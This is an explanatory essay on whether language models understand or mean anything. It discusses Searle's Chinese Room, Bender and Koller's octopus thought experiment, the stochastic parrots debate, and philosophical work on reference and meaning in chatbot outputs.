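Ordinary use of the word "understand" suggests that understanding doesn't depend on inner experience. People say that toddlers and dogs understand some of what they hear, without first settling what toddlers and dogs experience. Parents teach children to talk by responding to what the children do and say. Suppose someone is asked for the sum of 5 and 7 and correctly answers "12", but has the inner experience of hearing a question about 10 and 14. That experience seems irrelevant to whether the person understood. Dennett accuses Searle of confusing the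 claim that syntax can't produce meaning with the claim that it can't produce consciousness of meaning.

These objections leave Searle with a dilemma, though they don't show that the felt side of understanding is unimportant. If understanding doesn't require consciousness, the man's failure to notice any understanding of Chinese is weak evidence about whether the system he is running understands it. If understanding does require consciousness, the Chinese Room is an argument about whether programs can be conscious. In that case, neither good answers nor a complete map of a model's internal states could establish that it understands, unless someone had worked out which physical systems have experiences.

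## The view that meaning cannot be learned from text alone

Searle assumed that the answers from his room were perfect and asked whether that was enough for understanding. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, asked how a machine that has only ever seen text could learn to give such answers. They concluded in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020, that no amount of text would be enough, because text doesn't contain the information a learner needs to find out what it means.

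Bender and Koller objected to how researchers wrote about the neural models of the time, mainly Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2. BERT's developers, for example, had described training "a model that understands sentence relationships". Bender and Koller thought this was a gross exaggeration if "understands" had its ordinary sense, and that the word needed a definition if it was a technical term.

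The argument has a narrower target than many later discussions suggest. By "language model", Bender and Koller meant a system trained only to predict strings of text, which today describes pretraining. They wrote that their argument doesn't apply to a system that then learns from data such as reading-comprehension questions, because such data marks relations of meaning between pieces of text. Most chatbots also go through post-training, so the argument can't show by itself that they have learned no meaning.

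### Meaning as a relation

Bender and Koller use "form" for the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning connects form to something outside language. If *E* is the set of expressions in a language and *I* is the set of communicative intents, the things people try to get across, then meaning is a relation

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

Here *E* × *I* contains every possible pairing of an expression *e* with an intent *i*, and *M* contains only the pairs in which people can use *e* to convey *i*. Understanding an expression means recovering *i* from *e*.

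Suppose a guest says "It's cold in here" because she wants her host to shut the window. That sentence and that wish form a pair in *M*. The same sentence also pairs with other intents, since someone might say it to praise a wine cellar. What stays constant across all these uses is the standing meaning, roughly that the temperature around the speaker is low. If *S* is the set of standing meanings, a language such as English supplies a second relation:

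*C* ⊆ *E* × *S*

A speaker starts with an intent and chooses an expression whose standing meaning suits the situation. The listener gets the standing meaning from the expression, then uses the situation and guesses about the speaker to work out the intent. Sometimes the listener has to rely mostly on those guesses. When a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to realise that this means putting a hand inside the coat.

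Both relations connect expressions to something outside language. An intent may concern a window, but also a bank account, a file system or an imaginary world. A standing meaning needs an interpretation, such as a way of checking whether the sentence is true in a model of the world. This requirement is weaker than Harnad's, which is that every chain of definitions must end in the senses. It also leaves open what to say about a sentence that a machine prints. "The bridge is closed" has a standing meaning in English whoever or whatever produces it. Bender and Koller claim that a machine can't learn *C* or *M* from form.

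Some colleagues objected that "meaning" doesn't mean what the definition says. Bender and Koller replied that they had made the definition as general as they could. They argued that a theory linking sentences only to some deeper layer of sentence structure would ignore that a central function of language is to convey intents.

### The octopus test

To illustrate the argument, Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, alone on separate islands, who type messages to each other by telegraph over an underwater cable. An octopus called O taps the cable. O is extremely intelligent and very good at finding statistical patterns, but he knows no English and can't observe the islands. In time he learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. He also notices that certain words occur in similar contexts and perhaps treats them as roughly interchangeable. But if he were shown a coconut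 among other objects, he couldn't tell which one the word "coconut" referred to.

Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. This is a version of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages. O's version is easy because A has no reason to be suspicious.

O may do well for a while. A and B mostly exchanged trivial news to get through the long evenings, and such talk is mainly social, so O only has to produce new, coherent messages of the kind B used to send.

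Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions for building one, and asks how B's turned out and how to improve it. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so he can't build it. But the message resembles earlier ones about mangos and nails, to which B often replied "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may well be satisfied. If so, A has supplied all of the reply's meaning by assuming that it came from someone who had read the instructions and had an opinion about them.

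Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. To give a useful answer, O would have to connect the words to real sticks and a real bear, and think creatively. O can't do this, and Bender and Koller say he would fail the test at this point if A survived the bear.

Readers asked whether B might also have sent a vague reply, or might never have heard of bears. In *To Dissect an Octopus*, Julian Michael (2020) answers that readers who ask this are treating an illustration as a diagnostic test. Bender had written in an online chat at the conference that the example was meant to show what O's input lacks, and that it didn't much matter when O could fool A. B can reply "Cool idea" after picturing the catapult, while O can send it only because it fitted similar messages before.

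### Java without outputs and photographs without captions

In the bear story, A needs someone who can both understand the question and think of a good answer. Bender and Koller therefore add two tests that focus on meaning.

In a thought experiment, experimenters train a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The training data includes only the code, with no compiler and no examples of what a program outputs for a given input. Here, the meaning of a Java program is the function that maps each input to its output. After training, the experimenters ask the model to run a program and report the result.

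In the other test, a model learns from a large body of English text and a large collection of photographs, without being told which words go with which pictures. The experimenters then show it a photograph of dogs and ask how many are jumping. They may also tell it that Kim saw the picture and said "What a cute dog!", and ask it to mark the part of the picture that is cute.

Bender and Koller call both tests "ridiculous" and agree that they seem unfair, but argue that they seem so because the model's training data left out the meaning. Someone who knows what Java programs mean can run them, and someone who knows English can answer questions about a picture, so a model that had learned meaning should be able to do the same.

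Bender and Koller use these examples to argue that text doesn't carry enough information for a learner to find *M* or *C*, and that a system that hasn't learned them will eventually make mistakes that reveal this. Unlike Searle, they don't allow for perfect answers without meaning, which makes their position easier to test than his.

### Whether text carries the information

The pairs in *M* don't appear in a text, since half of each pair isn't text, but that doesn't rule out inferring them. Michael's example against Bender and Koller is the hidden Markov model, the kind of model IBM used for speech. Training can sometimes recover the model's unseen states from the labels alone. Someone must still match the recovered states to the real ones, but that is much easier than learning the whole model. Michael admits that the example favours the learner, who is told in advance what kind of model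 produced the data.

Michael also extends the octopus story. From the cable, O learns where every colour word falls on three scales, from light to dark, from warm to cool and from saturated to washed out, but he has no idea what these qualities are. Then he follows the cable ashore, and A shows him examples from the ends of each scale. He can now pick out lavender without ever having been shown it. Michael asks when O learned the meaning of the word, and finds it hard to accept any answer except "partly underwater, and partly on land".

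If this is right, O learned a good deal about meaning from form. A person who can see colours may learn a new colour word from a novel, and Michael argues that a sufficiently intelligent learner would end up knowing just as much if they read the novel before seeing the colours. Bender conceded some of this in the chat, writing that a "toe hold" combined with the structure of language could in principle get a learner "a long ways". The claim is then only that some part of meaning can't come from text, and the dispute is about how large that part is. The dictionary studies by Harnad's group suggest that it could be small.

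The Java example drew a similar objection. Code on GitHub includes unit tests, in which a programmer states what a function should return, for example that *square(7)* should equal 49. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from such tests, but say that its developer would first have to equip it to identify and interpret them, which would already be partial grounding. Michael replies that the developer needn't do anything. A model that predicts the next token will often have to predict a value like "49", and the reliable way to do that is to work out the function.

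Michael's argument is stronger here, because the developer in his version supplies only the training task that Bender and Koller allow. A subtler clue is that programmers nearly always pick items from a list using numbers within the list's length, so a learner can infer something about the results of the program's arithmetic. But Michael acknowledges that programmers have habits in choosing which cases to test, and that a learner that can't run programs may be unable to separate those habits from the rules of Java.

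Ordinary writing contains similar clues. People on the web put "tl;dr" ("too long; didn't read") before a summary, and a language model given an article followed by "tl;dr" may produce one. Bender and Koller suggest either that the model may have learned to find summaries without understanding the article, or that the person who declares that "tl;dr" stands for summarising may have given the model a signal that goes beyond form. But writers had already paired long posts with summaries in the training text, so it is hard to separate the extra signal from form.

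Bender and Koller raise a harder case, unsupervised machine translation. In 2018 researchers trained translation models on separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated sentences to link them. Bender and Koller admit that if such models became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They would then say that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This answer protects the claim about data but weakens the claim about behaviour, because it means a system could succeed at a task that seemed to depend on meaning. It also makes the photograph test look less absurd. If a learner can match two languages through their internal patterns, it might match words to pictures in the same way, provided the patterns are similar enough, which only an experiment could show.

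How much O could work out also depends on how he chooses between theories. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, compares him with early astronomers, who watched lights move across the sky without knowing what made them move. Many theories can fit the same records, and astronomers could choose among them with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler theory when all else is equal. O could likewise look for the simplest account of life on the islands that explains the messages. He can't do experiments there, but Johannes Kepler also relied on Tycho Brahe's earlier observations.

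The astronomers could see the lights, and Guerzhoy's exercises for students give the octopus O similar help by letting him notice that the messages change after dark or that certain words go with the tides. Guerzhoy says this may be "cheating" and asks whether constants such as π could play the same role within the messages. They could for an octopus who already knew about circles, but a language model starts with no such knowledge. From text alone, it might work out how things are related but not which things they are, just as Searle's man could read the same symbols as chess moves or stock prices. A large body of text rules out most of these rival readings, but Guerzhoy doesn't show that it rules out all of them.

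Another objection was that a network's internal representations might themselves be meanings. Bender and Koller answered that these capture some similarities between words, which are only a weak reflection of meaning. They argued that the representations aren't standing meanings, because they have no interpretation, and aren't intents, because nobody could build a coconut catapult from them. In Luohan Academy's *Chris Potts*, the linguist Christopher Potts sees "a lot of evidence" that models are learning to map words to the concepts people have, which would put the models "on the road to true understanding". If Potts is right, the networks have learned something close to *C*, a possibility that can't be ruled out without looking inside them.

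### Whether the octopus must give himself away

With enough text, O could perhaps keep producing sensible replies without learning any meaning. Bender and Koller reply that people constantly form new intents about a changing world, so O "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". They accept that such a system might score well in an evaluation that doesn't demand perfection.

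This step doesn't work as it stands, because memorising isn't the only way to deal with endless new messages. A child who has learned to carry digits can do sums that nobody has written down. O also generalises in the original story by treating words from similar contexts as interchangeable. To complete the argument, Bender and Koller would need to show that no finite procedure O could learn from the cable would give good replies in new situations. The catapult and bear examples make this seem plausible but don't prove it.

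The claim is also hard to refute, because it requires only that O would fail some test. Koller said in the conference chat that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" a learner of this kind. Michael points out that this is a weak claim. If a model passes one test, a defender of the claim can always say that a more sensitive test would have exposed it, so neither side can easily persuade the other with test results.

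Some people who share part of Bender and Koller's outlook have given up the claim about behaviour. *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (2022) accepts that with enough data and parameters a model could in theory become indistinguishable from a person communicating over a wire, and reports that Potts argued for a similar conclusion that year. It doubts that making models larger is a realistic way to get there. It also suggests that tests of input and output may not be enough to establish understanding, so researchers may need to look inside the model.

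### The bear prompt on real models

Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2 in December 2019. They gave it a plain request for help from someone with only sticks, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" They then wrote a more elaborate prompt, in which a character called Robinson asks a survivalist for advice, and printed the first five continuations without selecting among them. In one, the survivalist told Robinson to take a stick, punch the bear and run to the store. In another, he told him to go back to civilisation and fetch a gun. In the others, he told Robinson to hold the sticks overhead until his heart stopped, told him to strap them to his chest and run, or just offered the hashtag "#YouCanDoIt". When they replaced the survivalist with Crocodile Dundee, the advice was "Just hug it and die."

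They also prompted GPT-2 with "Three plus five equals". It continued with seven, six, ten and five, and once with no number. They concluded that GPT-2 could not do this sum, and said they would argue the same of "any pure LM", meaning any model that had learned only to predict text.

GPT-2's answers are weaker evidence than they look. O has to imitate B and has practised by predicting B's messages, whereas GPT-2 learned to continue web pages. A web page that opens with a man shouting about a bear is more likely to be a story or a joke than sound advice. Michael notes that people also write more about the unusual than the obvious, so "black sheep" is a common phrase. Even an exact copy of a human mind would produce falsehoods if its task were to predict what people write. A bad continuation may therefore be the result of a poor prompt.

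In 2020 the blogger Gwern Branwen ran several of the prompts on GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. According to Michael, GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and, after some coaxing, gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. GPT-3 was a fairer test of the claim than a current chatbot would be, because at that time it had been trained only to predict text. Michael isn't impressed by the bear advice. The training text almost certainly contained guidance on wild animals, such as national parks publish, and GPT-3 may have roughly recalled it, whereas the story was about handling a new situation and anticipating what A needs. GPT-3 also needed carefully worded prompts, which makes it look like a poor partner in an emergency.

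GPT-3's developers ran a test closer to its training, asking people to tell its news articles from real ones. People were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. But writing a news article involves no exchange with a reader and needn't deal with anything new. Bender told Michael that a person's abilities surely go far beyond writing journalism.

The arithmetic is harder to explain away, because Bender and Koller had extended their prediction to every pure language model. Guerzhoy cites a 2023 study, *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, in which small networks learned to add whole numbers. He concludes that Bender and Koller had underestimated how much a learner's built-in biases can help it model what its data describes. Written sums do resemble unit tests, as a defender could reply, because each gives a problem with its result. But ordinary text contains many written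 sums, so this reply concedes that pure text can carry this kind of information. The study doesn't show that the networks could count objects such as coconuts.

### The stochastic parrot

Bender repeated the argument a year later in a much better-known paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), written with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Much of the paper is about other matters, including the environmental cost of large models, bias in their training data and how poorly that data is collected. The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a short passage about why people find sense in a model's output. It describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data (quoted in *ChatGPT in Deep Time*, an essay on a novel by Kate Mildenhall). The system follows probabilities about how the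 forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and a parrot repeats words without knowing what they mean.

According to the passage, a model's text has no basis in an intent to communicate, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine can't do this. In *🎯🦜*, a line-by-line reading of the passage, Salvaggio (2026) notes the easy rebuttal that much of the web consists of people sharing thoughts with listeners. Salvaggio replies that the data preserves only the surface of this activity and leaves out the intent behind it.

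That reply supports the denial of intent much better than it supports the denials of a model of the world and a model of the reader. Whether a network has a model of the world depends on what training has built inside it. Bender and Koller's argument about missing pairs doesn't settle this, since a learner could represent the relations among islands, ropes and coconuts without having seen any of them. Salvaggio takes the denial of a model of the world to mean that the text reflects the way people talk, with all its biases and gaps, and not the present state of the world. On this reading, connecting the model to a train timetable changes little, because the model still receives the information as text. Salvaggio finds the denial of a model of the reader hardest to accept, because companies now use human ratings to fit a model's answers to an imagined reader.

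The phrase "stitching together" sequences from the training data describes a trigram model well but a transformer less well, because embeddings let a transformer generalize beyond those sequences.

Bender went further in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* quotes her as saying that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and comparing such a system to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Taken literally, this is wrong, because models repeatedly get sums right and a toy that answers at random would not. The remark is more defensible as a point about the objective of pretraining. Michael observes that a model trained on text may reproduce true facts, common beliefs, what American schools teach and what the news reports. These mostly agree, but nothing in the training distinguishes the true ones. In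 this sense correctness is a by-product of predicting text, though it can be a very reliable one.

As the phrase spread, people began applying it to artificial intelligence in general. Bender told *IEEE Spectrum* in 2026 that she had meant it only as a description of large language models that generate text, and not as an insult, according to AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”*. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives a reason for resisting the wider use. She argues that "artificial intelligence" has never named a coherent set of technologies, since people apply it to chess programs, protein-structure predictors and face-matching systems as well as to language models. Mitchell published an essay in 2026 titled *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*.

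In their 2020 paper, Bender and Koller had already written that if developers add data such as photographs or records of successful conversations, a system could conceivably learn meaning to the extent that the data represents what speakers intend. A captioned photograph of a dog shows what speakers mean by "dog", but a photograph is much less help with a remark like "It's cold in here", where the listener has to work out what the speaker wants.

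## Whether a model's sentences mean anything

Even if Bender and Koller are right that a machine can't learn from text what English sentences mean, the sentences it prints might still mean something. The French sentences in a phrasebook have meaning, although the book can't understand French. If a chatbot prints "A bat is stuck in the window," the output may be an English sentence about a bat, and so true or false, or it may be a string of letters that only looks like a sentence.

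Marks can have the shape of a sentence without saying anything. In an example adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, ants crawling over sand accidentally leave a trail that spells out a sentence about bats. A passer-by can read the trail, but the ants haven't said anything about bats. If a woman called Sita texts the same sentence to a friend, she has said something about them. Philosophers disagree about what makes the difference, and about whether a language model is more like Sita or the ants.

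### Meaning and the speaker's intention

One long tradition explains the difference by what Sita intends. In 1957 the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to affect the hearer's mind, partly by getting the hearer to recognise that intention. He hoped to explain the meanings of words and sentences in the same way. David Kaplan later argued that when two words sound alike, the speaker's intention determines which one she has uttered.

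Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) apply this tradition to chatbots in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that an output has a literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it, and that language models have no such intentions. They conclude that the outputs are meaningless, though they don't deny that people find them useful.

Their first examples use ambiguous words. "Bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Suppose Sita sees a dark shape in the window, takes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they take her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge what she said to be false. If so, her intention fixed the meaning of "bat", even though her listeners had good reason to understand it differently.

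Pronouns raise the same difficulty. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," either woman may be wearing the glasses, and they may belong to either. Words like "tall" depend on a comparison. "Malik is quite tall," said of a five-year-old who measures 130 centimetres, is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds and false if she is comparing him with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that in each case only the speaker's intention can settle what she has said, so nothing settles it when a model produces the sentence.

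They then extend the argument to sentences with no such gaps. Any string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and conventions differ even between kinds of English. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in Britain and about footwear in Canada. A speaker can't make a word mean whatever she likes, but she must somehow connect her words to one set of conventions. In their view, this requires her to have beliefs about what the words mean and to intend to express something with them.

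This is the weakest step in the argument. In the examples, the conventions of English allow a few meanings, and the speaker's intention determines which one applies. Without an intention, it may follow only that the sentence is ambiguous, in which case it still has more than one meaning. To show that the string isn't English at all without an intention behind it, Hattiangadi and Schoubye need to rule out every other way of connecting it to the conventions, including those their opponents propose.

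They don't require speakers to think about conventions, which small children can't do. The necessary attitudes can be implicit. Sita, for example, has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment. If a thought containing the animal concept leads her to speak, that is enough for her to intend to talk about the animal.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think models lack even this. A model receives text as numbered tokens, which often don't match a language's meaningful units. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, so nothing in its design marks its input as language. Training rewards it for predicting tokens, not for expressing anything. To write, the program picks each token partly at random, so it may answer the same question inconsistently, whereas Sita chooses among different ways of saying one thing.

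Hattiangadi and Schoubye also write that a model encodes "bat" in the same list of numbers whether the word refers to an animal or to equipment. That is true of the embedding that enters a transformer's first layer, but later layers mix in information from the surrounding words. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, cite strong evidence that language models generally encode and select fine-grained senses of words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could fairly reply that a state can distinguish two uses of a word without being about animals or cricket, but their second premise would then depend on what the states inside a network represent.

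### Why the outputs seem meaningful

If the outputs are meaningless, people's success in using them needs an explanation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye offer one by returning to the example of the ants. If Sita comes across the ants' trail, she will probably read it as a sentence about one kind of bat or the other, even if she knows how it got there. In effect, she pretends that a competent English speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call what she finds "ersatz meaning", and they think readers supply it to chatbots' outputs in the same way.

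This pretence can lead to knowledge. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." On their view, "bat" doesn't refer to anything, but the reader takes it to refer to the animal because that makes the answer relevant and probably true. A reader who took it to mean a baseball bat wouldn't have misunderstood the chatbot, but would learn nothing from the answer.

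The account explains how a reader chooses an interpretation, but not why that interpretation is so often true. Pretending that somebody wrote the ants' trail wouldn't help Sita find real bats. A chatbot's answers are reliable partly because people wrote true sentences in its training text, and opponents of intentionalism think this same connection to people's writing gives the outputs their meaning.

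### How a word travels

Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell held versions of an older theory, that a name refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. Against this, Saul Kripke argued that someone who knows only that Richard Feynman is a famous physicist, and nothing that distinguishes him from Murray Gell-Mann, can still refer to Feynman. On his account, the speaker can do so because Feynman's parents gave him the name and used it with their friends, and it passed from person to person in a chain that reaches the speaker.

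Putnam made a similar point about words for kinds of things. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech. But if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech," what they say is false, so their word "beech" still refers to beeches. They rely on experts who can tell the trees apart, which Putnam called the division of linguistic labour. Kripke's and Putnam's arguments are the main source of semantic externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

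Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, used externalism to challenge the argument that a system with access only to form can't refer. They imagine a student, Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. He reads a one-sentence article, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete," and texts the news to a friend. Kurt Gödel actually proved this, so Luke has said something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead.

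If a language model trains on the same article and prints the same claim, it is hard to see why its lack of experience with Peano should matter, since Luke has no such experience either. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that a model's input consists of strings that people have used to refer to things. The strings have that history whether or not the model has access to it, just as the name "Peano" has a history that Luke doesn't know.

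They think what matters is whether a model belongs to the community of speakers that has passed the name along. They find the usual arguments that it doesn't belong unconvincing, but they don't claim to have shown that it does. Their closing example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and has learned to exchange text messages through a screen. Most people would say that Izzy has joined the community and can refer to Peano.

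Izzy's case is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. It is weaker evidence about language models, because Izzy is a person who presumably wants things and means to communicate, as his message "Get me out of here!" suggests. Critics who think models lack intentions can therefore accept everything Mandelkern and Linzen say about him.

The bat sentence raises a further difficulty because "bat" has two relevant histories, one leading back to animals and the other to equipment, whereas "Peano" has only one. Both histories of "bat" are in the training text, so the word's history alone can't determine which of them a new occurrence continues. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that externalism explains how a word gets connected to things outside the speaker's head, but they deny that it removes the need for an intention to use one word and not the other.

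### Whether borrowing a word takes an intention

Kripke himself seems to require people who pick up a name to intend, at that point, to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. If he hears "Napoleon" and decides it would be a nice name for his pet aardvark, he hasn't joined the chain that leads back to the emperor.

In *Language Models and Externalism*, a reply to Mandelkern and Linzen published in *Computational Linguistics*, Ostertag (2025) criticizes what he calls naïve externalism, the view that a word's history settles its reference regardless of what speakers think or intend. Mandelkern and Linzen don't explicitly adopt this view, but Ostertag thinks their most direct argument that language models' words refer depends on it.

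His main argument concerns Putnam's example of Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is made of XYZ instead of H₂O. People there call XYZ "water". A naïve externalist can explain why "water" on Earth refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, because only H₂O has played a part in the word's history here. But every sample of H₂O also contains oxygen, so oxygen has played just as large a part, and the history doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen.

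Deferring to experts doesn't obviously help, because chemists who say "water" in the presence of H₂O are also in the presence of oxygen. Ordinary speakers might defer only to what chemists say about pure samples, but they would then have to ignore chemists' other uses of the word, such as asking for a glass of drinking water. Even in the laboratory, chemists use "water" more or less strictly depending on the experiment. A theory that leaves out speakers' attitudes can't easily explain how speakers defer to the right uses and ignore the others.

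Ostertag shows that a word's history doesn't fully explain what it refers to, but his example weakens naïve externalism more than it weakens the case that a language model's words refer. Whatever made "water" refer to H₂O and not to oxygen did so among the people who established the word. Luke can pick up the word from them without repeating their work or knowing any chemistry. The remaining dispute is about whether a model can borrow words too. If it can, it can presumably borrow them with their reference already settled.

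Ostertag agrees that a model's outputs could in principle refer if models had the right intentions, or if borrowing reference didn't require deference, but he doubts that either is the case. Mandelkern and Linzen had thought that borrowing required at most a very minimal intention to use words as one's community does. Children have this intention even though they can't describe it, while ants don't have it. Mandelkern and Linzen left open whether models do.

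Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no mental states at all and argues that the names they print still refer. Koch distinguishes a stronger reading of Kripke's condition, which requires speakers to intend to keep a name's reference, from a weaker one, which requires only that they don't intend to change it. A system with no intentions automatically meets the weaker requirement. Kripke's example of someone giving an old name to a pet aardvark doesn't help decide between the readings, because that person fails both requirements.

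The weaker reading does not imply that the ants' marks have meaning. The ants do not intend to change the reference of "bat", but they never received the word from anybody, whereas a model's training text comes from people who were using it. Koch's approach is therefore a coherent way to give meaning to names in a model's output. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls it "needlessly controversial", since it depends on a disputed theory of reference. It also suits names better than the rest of a sentence, because nobody baptised anything "stuck" or "in".

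### Changing the theory of content

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think that philosophers have built their theories around human speakers and need to revise them before applying them to machines. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe it, Cappelen and Dever's 2021 book, *Making AI Intelligible*, proposes that people keep a sort of mental file on each thing they have a name for. Much of the information in the file may be false, but the name refers to whatever was the main cause of that information. For a machine, the corresponding cause is the main source of a set of information in its training. The account doesn't require any intention to defer.

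This works well for "Peano", because Peano is the main cause of what people have written using that name, including their mistakes. It works less well for "bat", because animals and sports equipment have both caused a great deal of text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of "Muhammad", a name millions of people have. If a famous boxer were the main source of the information a model associates with the name, the name would refer to him even when the model was telling some other Muhammad about his credit score. A defender could answer that a network's internal states separate different Muhammads by context, as they separate the two kinds of bat. Each state would then need its own main cause, and the theory would depend on details of the network that Cappelen and Dever's principle leaves out.

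Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object that most effects don't represent their causes. Some philosophers answer that a state represents its cause only if it has acquired the function of tracking it. Whether training can give a model's states that function is a separate question.

In later work Cappelen and Dever go much further. Their "Whole Hog Thesis", as quoted by Stone and Stojnić, is that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", with beliefs and desires. Cappelen and Dever think the judgments people make when they use chatbots are too reliable to dismiss, and infer that the theories must change to fit them. Stone and Stojnić complain that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what a communicative intention would be in ChatGPT's case.

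### Libraries, photocopiers and new names

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written but have no thoughts of their own. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call this view "bibliotechnism" and ask, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, whether a model's sentences could mean anything if it is true. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, as it does in every printed copy. It still refers to him on copies made by accident, such as when a page falls into a faulty photocopier. The copies have derivative meaning, which comes from the basic meaning of the biographer's word.

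Unlike a copier, models also print sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald therefore imagine a simple program that takes a sentence and replaces any name in it with another. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564," it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564," which is false but meaningful. The new sentence gets the meaning of its words from one source and its structure from another.

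A sentence can be grammatical and still make no sense, as in "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail". Lederman and Mahowald propose that a model's sentences have derivative meaning because the model is sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible. It reliably produces intelligible text, but it would have produced gibberish if it had been trained on gibberish. A trigram model is a borderline case. Its short phrases may have meaning, but it connects the beginning of a long sentence to the end only through the words in between, so Lederman and Mahowald doubt that the whole sentence has meaning. A program that drew single words at random might print "A bat is stuck in the window", but only by luck, and the result would not be a sentence, just as the ants' trail is not.

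Lederman and Mahowald describe a model as copying individual words from its training text. This is at best a simplification, because a trained network has no store of earlier occurrences of "bat" to copy. During training, each occurrence slightly changed parameters that the network uses for every other word too. The causal connection between those occurrences and the model's output is therefore much more diffuse than the one between an original and its photocopy.

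Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning, because a copier preserves a text that somebody wrote with certain intentions. They deny that models do this. They imagine people who speak a language with exactly the same sentences as English, used in the same patterns, but with quite different meanings. A model trained on those people's writing would end up with the same parameters as one trained on English, and would print the same strings. They conclude that models are sensitive to the patterns and not to intelligibility. But a photocopier would also make identical copies of a book in either language, and each copy would have the meaning of its original. So the example shows that the model doesn't detect meanings, but not that its output fails to inherit them.

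New names are a harder problem for bibliotechnism, and Lederman and Mahowald raise it themselves. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name and give facts about the person under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet for the rights of the third estate, became increasingly paranoid, sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody in the training text had used it for him. They also expected that a model could draw a new picture out of typed characters, name its parts and describe the picture using those names, in which case both the names and the things named would be new.

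If the new names are only derivatively meaningful, the intentions behind them must come from somewhere other than the training text. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

- The people who rate a model's answers in post-training might supply them. But models without such training also seem to produce meaningful text.
- The developers might intend the model's words to have their ordinary meanings, as the maker of a thermometer intends its numbers to be temperatures. A reply to Koch, *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, also looks to design for the source of meaning. But two teams could build identical models, one for conversation and one for measuring the probability of sentences, and it would be odd if only the first produced meaningful text.
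- The user might intend the name to refer to whoever fits the description. But a random program might have produced the same prompt.
- The reader might supply the meaning, as Cappelen and Dever suggest in part of their book. But readers can make equally good sense of words that the wind has drawn in sand.

They find the last of these the most promising for bibliotechnism. They also offer a different explanation, that GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if these explain its behaviour well. Anyone who gives this theory some credence should therefore count the new names as some evidence that models have such states.

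A simpler explanation is that the model introduces the name with a description. Kripke allowed that people can do this, and Koch suggests that language models could in principle do it too. If "the French Revolution" and "the Committee of Public Safety" already have derivative meaning, the description picks out Robespierre, and the new name can refer to him. This explains the name's reference, but Lederman and Mahowald could ask what makes the output an introduction of a name if nobody intended it as one.

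Stone and Stojnić give an example in which the speaker's intention seems not to matter. A friend plays the same game and writes the same text about Marion Starlight, but is thinking of another revolutionary, Paul Barras, and has muddled the facts. Stone and Stojnić judge that the text is still about Robespierre. If they are right, a description can fix what a new name refers to even when the speaker meant someone else.

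### Meaning by convention

Stone and Stojnić see the dispute as a choice of which claim to reject from three that can't all be true: that chatbots' sentences are meaningful, that meaningful sentences need communicative intentions, and that chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim, and Cappelen and Dever reject the third. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, for people as well as for machines.

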